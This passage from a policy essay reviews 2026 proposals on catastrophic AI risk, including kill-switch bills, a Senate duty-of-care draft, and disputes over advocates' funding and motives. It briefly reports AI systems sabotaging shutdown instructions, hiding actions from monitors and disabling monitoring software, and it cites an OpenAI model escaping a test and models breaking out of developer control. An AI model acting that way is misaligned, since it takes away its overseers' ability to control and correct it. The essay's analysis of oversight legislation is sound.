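Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. No committee or chamber is known to have voted on it. The bill may still make other bills more acceptable by making them look moderate, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

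Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on July 23. It would require large AI companies to be able to slow down, restrict or shut off their most powerful systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from those systems. The department would update these definitions every year, so they would be less likely to go out of date than SB 1047's fixed sum.

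The secretary could give an order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behavior by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage, a much lower threshold than the 50 casualties or $1 billion in several state bills. Other kinds require no harm, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer had not intended.

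A company whose model disables the software that monitors it would have to report this within 15 days of learning of it. If the secretary ordered a shutdown, the company would have to comply as soon as practicable, even while appealing. It could ask the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. The fine for ignoring the order could reach $20 million a day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

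The bill has gaps that matter for the worst disasters. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the emergency power applies only after an incident has occurred. That may be enough if the incident is a model caught disabling its monitor, but it would be useless if the first incident is an attack that nobody can stop. The bill also seems to leave out models that companies use only internally, because it covers technology offered to outside customers. Many people who fear superintelligence expect the danger to begin with models that companies use for their own research.

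The bill also exempts incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran cite the Hugging Face incident as a reason for the bill, yet it began when an OpenAI model escaped from a test. The exemption requires a controlled environment, so a court probably wouldn't apply it to the escaped model, but the drafters could have made this clearer.

The bill's text contains neither "catastrophic" nor "extinction", but its sponsors warn of catastrophe in their publicity. The headline of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) refers to AI systems that can cause "catastrophic harm", and Lieu says in the announcement that powerful systems can "go rogue" and resist human intervention. Tennessee's combined bill, by contrast, addressed catastrophic risk in its text, while the news coverage focused on children.

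The supporters quoted in the announcement gave different reasons for wanting the bill. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that the bill would help American AI accelerate. Connor Leahy, now head of ControlAI's US office, called it a great step in the right direction and said that more work was needed on "the risk of human extinction posed by superintelligent AI". In 2023 Leahy had co-written the essay accusing AI safety advocates of lying about their aims. His statement shows how someone who holds that view can back a moderate bill openly, since a legislator who read the announcement would know that he saw the bill as a first step.

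Lieu made a more practical argument in an opinion piece. On June 12, the Commerce Department had issued an export control order that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline, because officials thought their safeguards could not prevent a catastrophic cyberattack. Lieu argued that the government had improvised with a trade law and had no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a shutdown. The episode complicates the case for small rules, because officials got two frontier models taken offline without a modest AI law to build on. But it also gave Lieu his best argument for a law with clear procedures, which companies might prefer to another surprise.

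The bill, H.R. 9917, has not become law. A separate House bill introduced the same day, the FRONTIER Act, deals more with transparency. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it would set a national standard for publishing information about models, auditing developers and reporting potentially catastrophic incidents, with duties that depend on a developer's size. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to two committees, but no vote.

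### Two objections on the Senate floor

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, also proposed a kill-switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a shutdown mechanism, but the company would decide whether to use it. Kennedy warned that a model able to improve itself might, in the worst case, escape effective human control.

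On September 16 he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he thought the requirement was open-ended and might affect search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

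Paul objected to the breadth of the bill and the speed of the procedure. The day after, he told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry that quickly. A sponsor could answer much of his objection by holding hearings and defining "advanced model" more tightly. He did not dismiss the danger as too silly to discuss or ask who was behind the bill. Kennedy was gloomier about his party as a whole, saying "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything that I can say," as quoted in Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

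Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by the same shortcut on September 29. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. Warner promised to keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the November elections.

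Unanimous consent is a poor measure of support, because one senator's objection can block a bill that the other 99 like. Still, neither a Republican's blunt talk of losing control nor a Democrat's more technical title satisfied every senator.

### The Senate's duty of care

The proposal with the most powerful negotiators never had a public text. In September, Senate majority leader John Thune was discussing a bill on catastrophic risk with Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it considered unsafe, and federal courts would have a role in disputes.

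Under the proposed duty, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable precautions, according to a later report, Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). SB 1047 also required reasonable care, and it barred unreasonably dangerous releases. California's governor vetoed that bill, but two years later Republican leaders in the Senate were negotiating over a national version of its strongest provision.

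Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. For supporters of the incremental strategy, this could be a success or a serious loss. State transparency laws may have given companies and their allies a reason to negotiate over a single federal law that would spare them a growing number of state ones. But if Congress overrode the state laws and then weakened the federal duty, the country could end up with fewer rules than before. Advocates would need to compare the final text with the state laws it replaced, including their reporting deadlines and audits.

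The negotiators disagreed about who should run safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz wrote that the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, a description that leaves out loss of control. A law limited to weapons would give the government little basis for blocking a model that deceived its developer but did not help terrorists. Soares's worry about discussing only bioweapons would then apply to the law as well as to the discussion.

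Cruz had also canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. Advocates often hope that concern about children will lead legislators to address catastrophic risk, but in this case child safety work displaced the AI session, at least briefly.

The talks soon lost momentum. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Six days later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the elections was almost gone. By September 29, it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

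Democrats outside these talks were using much the same language. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the top Commerce Committee Democrat's framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, announced on the same day as a House Democrat's draft to help people sue AI developers. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had introduced a broader bipartisan bill covering national security, civil liberties and protections for workers. Congress had passed neither the bills that concentrated on catastrophe nor those that combined it with more familiar concerns.

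| Proposal | Main power | How its sponsors describe the danger | Furthest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban, with a pause on advanced AI | Systems that could disempower humanity | Unveiled in September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Government can order a shutdown after an incident | AI that goes rogue and causes catastrophic harm | Introduced in the House |
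| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies must be able to shut models down | A self-improving model beyond human control | Blocked by one senator |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Government can block some releases | Catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear threats | Talks stalled before any text was public |

### Proposals from Anthropic and in Britain

In October 2026, Anthropic proposed draft legislation. A company that proposes rules for its own industry invites suspicion that it wrote them to suit itself, even if it describes the danger frankly. Legislators can check for this without guessing at motives. They can ask whether Anthropic already does everything a draft requires while its rivals do not, whether the costs fall mainly on smaller developers, whether the draft would cancel stricter state laws, and whether an outsider could overrule the company's judgment that a model is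 safe. A draft that did badly on all four questions could still reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but lawmakers would know what they would give up by passing it.

In Britain, ControlAI had briefed many of the parliamentarians who support its campaign, and some of these supporters proposed an amendment on emergency shutdown powers. The idea is close to the AI Kill Switch Act, but it faced a different obstacle, because a British government with a large majority can usually defeat an amendment it dislikes, whatever individual members have signed. The parliamentarians had stated their aim openly, and ministers could reject the amendment without accusing them of hiding anything.

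### Suspicion after the aim is public

These proposals were open about their aims, so nobody could plausibly accuse Sanders of concealing a wish to ban superintelligence, or call Leahy's fear of extinction a secret when it was in the sponsors' own announcement. Some opponents attacked the ideas instead. A week after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) described it as inspired by science fiction and argued that shutdown switches would create the danger they were supposed to prevent. That objection would apply even if the bill's backers were completely trustworthy.

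But the bill's supporters also came under attack in July over their funding, and being open about the bill's aim doesn't answer that complaint. The announcement of the Kill Switch Act listed the groups in favor but not their donors, as is normal for such announcements. Some of this information is public elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute, whose representative endorsed the bill, has disclosed that its largest donation came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

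Supporters could forestall the charge by listing their major donors in the same document as their endorsement. This would take little effort, though it might give hostile reporters an easier story. It would help a legislator judge whether the endorsements were independent, but not whether the bill defined an incident well.

AI companies face a different suspicion when they warn of danger. In mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk also supported the call. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, quotes Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, saying that no industry or chief executive had ever asked him for regulation. The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, suggested that financial trouble may be behind the companies' calls to slow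 down.

A company that is running short of money and a company that is frightened of its own models would both want a slowdown that binds their rivals too, because the race is expensive and whoever stops alone loses customers. We therefore can't tell from calls for a slowdown which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. Better evidence would come from what companies do when safety costs them money, such as delaying a profitable model when no law requires it. Statements by people who give something up are also more persuasive. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said in September that he had resigned partly because colleagues in the industry sincerely thought AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His resignation is hard to explain as a way of raising money for Anthropic, though it doesn't show that those colleagues are right.

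The Prospect's explanation of the companies' motives is a reason to look closely at the terms they ask for, especially any public money, exemption from competition law or protection from lawsuits. Even if it is correct, it does not settle whether a slowdown would be good policy.

### Official inquiries into funders and motives

By then, officials had been asking who was behind AI safety work for almost three years. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties, including Zoe Lofgren, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. The agency was setting up its AI Safety Institute and planned to work with outside researchers. The committee leaders complained that the agency had not explained how it would choose these researchers, and that much AI safety research had not gone through proper peer review and cited other work from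 the same small community.

Press reports connected the letter to the think tank RAND, which had received more than $15 million that year from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, much of it for work on AI and biological threats. The funding made the story appealing to people suspicious of effective altruism, but the letter's signers asked for open competition and sound research. That request was reasonable regardless of who funded RAND, and an agency could meet it by publishing its criteria and sending the work to independent reviewers. Lofgren raised the same concern again in 2024, when she told Wiener that the science was too young to support SB 1047.

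In a more accusatory letter in November 2024, Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to look into foreign influence on American AI policy and singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization. Cruz questioned whether it should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people doing political work in the United States for foreign interests to declare it. The law exempts genuine academic and scientific work, so the disagreement was largely about whether advising officials on AI rules is research or politics.

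The Centre for the Governance of AI had not hidden that it was British or that it worked on the risks of advanced AI. Cruz's complaint was about who was entitled to influence American policy and whether they had filed the right forms, so even a group that was candid about extinction risk could face it.

Less than two years later, Cruz was negotiating over a bill on catastrophic AI risk. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may have wanted to control a bill he thought was coming anyway. Either way, his earlier suspicion of people who warned about AI did not permanently stop him from engaging with the subject. This counts against the stronger version of the claim that lost trust ruins later efforts, although he may have been listening to different groups in 2026 from the ones he had suspected.

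In October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would hurt startups, and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that startups were among its most important customers and that it had supported exemptions for them. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its requirements.

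That is a fairly good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush small rivals, but a weaker one to the broader worry that a large company gains when its existing practices become the legal standard. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 also fits poorly with Sacks's theory. If Anthropic hoped that alarm would win the government's support, the government instead put the company's two best models out of use. But a strategy can fail, so the order doesn't prove that Anthropic never had one.

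Sacks made his accusation in response to an essay in which Clark was unusually frank about his fear and did not disguise it as concern about something else. Clark's candor drew the attack, which gives advocates reason to doubt that openness will end suspicion.

### Effective altruism as a target

By September 2026, the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism itself. The movement, which philosophers in Oxford largely began around 2010, tries to work out how to do the most good. Many members give to causes such as malaria prevention. Others, backed by a few very wealthy donors, have built much of the field that studies catastrophic risk from AI.

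Effective altruism is easy to attack politically. One of its best-known donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, and some of its members reason about the far future in ways that outsiders find cold or bizarre. Critics can therefore make a bill seem disreputable by calling it the work of effective altruists, without identifying a fault in its text.

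One reply is that a bill can be good even if its supporters have odd associations. Another is that the description no longer fits many of the people involved. Sanders regularly criticizes billionaires, Moran is a conservative Texan who says that AI should keep advancing, and Kennedy wants companies to control their own off switches. It is hard to see what hidden agenda a single movement could have that would require all three.

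Part of the criticism still holds despite these replies. When a small number of donors pay for the research, the advocacy groups and the training of future staffers, the people they support may come to share the same blind spots. The House Science Committee made a version of this criticism when it complained about researchers citing one another. The best response is more outside review and a wider range of funders. Hiding the shared funding would be the worst response, because reporters have repeatedly found it and each discovery makes it look more sinister than it was.

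Some of the attacks may also have little to do with what the movement does. Forlini reported that opponents of regulation can use them to discredit concern about AI in general. If that is the purpose, advocates won't stop the attacks by being more honest, though they may make them less convincing to a legislator who already knows what the advocates think and who pays them.

### A different audience from 2024

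The national bills' failures so far are almost no evidence of whether stating the aim openly helps. SB 1047, which was mildly worded, passed both chambers of California's legislature in 2024, while the blunter national bills of 2026 had not passed even one chamber. But Congress passes a far smaller share of its bills than California does. In recent Congresses, only about one bill in 50 has become law. If each of five AI bills had a 2% chance, all five would fail about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). If stating the aim openly doubled each bill's chance to 4%, all five would still fail about 82% of the time.

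Republican leaders discussed blocking dangerous models in 2026, which would have been surprising two years earlier, but this doesn't show that advocates' franker language worked, because many other things had also changed. Models had become much more capable, several had broken out of their developers' control, and the heads of the largest companies were asking the industry to slow down. Ya Libnan reports that AI-related shares fell around the world after those calls. Lieu and Moran could also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that works on AI risk, in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. When Wiener wrote SB 1047, he had no comparable incidents to point to.

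These events probably made it easier and more persuasive for politicians to speak openly about catastrophic risk. In 2024, a politician who mentioned AI escaping human control risked ridicule, but by September 2026 it was in the news. Bills from that month are therefore poor evidence about whether Wiener should have named extinction.

Even the new alarm had not produced a law. Stanciuc quotes Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, who listed things Congress had left undone, such as the budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Warner said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Neither man blamed the advocates' motives or their choice of words. Congress was busy, an election was weeks away, and the president was resisting more oversight, all of which would have hindered a bill however its backers described it.

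A fairer test would compare bills introduced in the same legislature and month that differ only in how they describe the danger. Two senators could introduce bills with the same duties, one presented as protection against loss of control and the other as ordinary product safety. Researchers could then record which attracted more cosponsors and what opponents said about each. Kennedy's and Warner's bills come closest so far. They reached the Senate within two weeks of each other, but their sponsors were from different parties, their duties probably differed, and a single objection stopped each bill before a vote.
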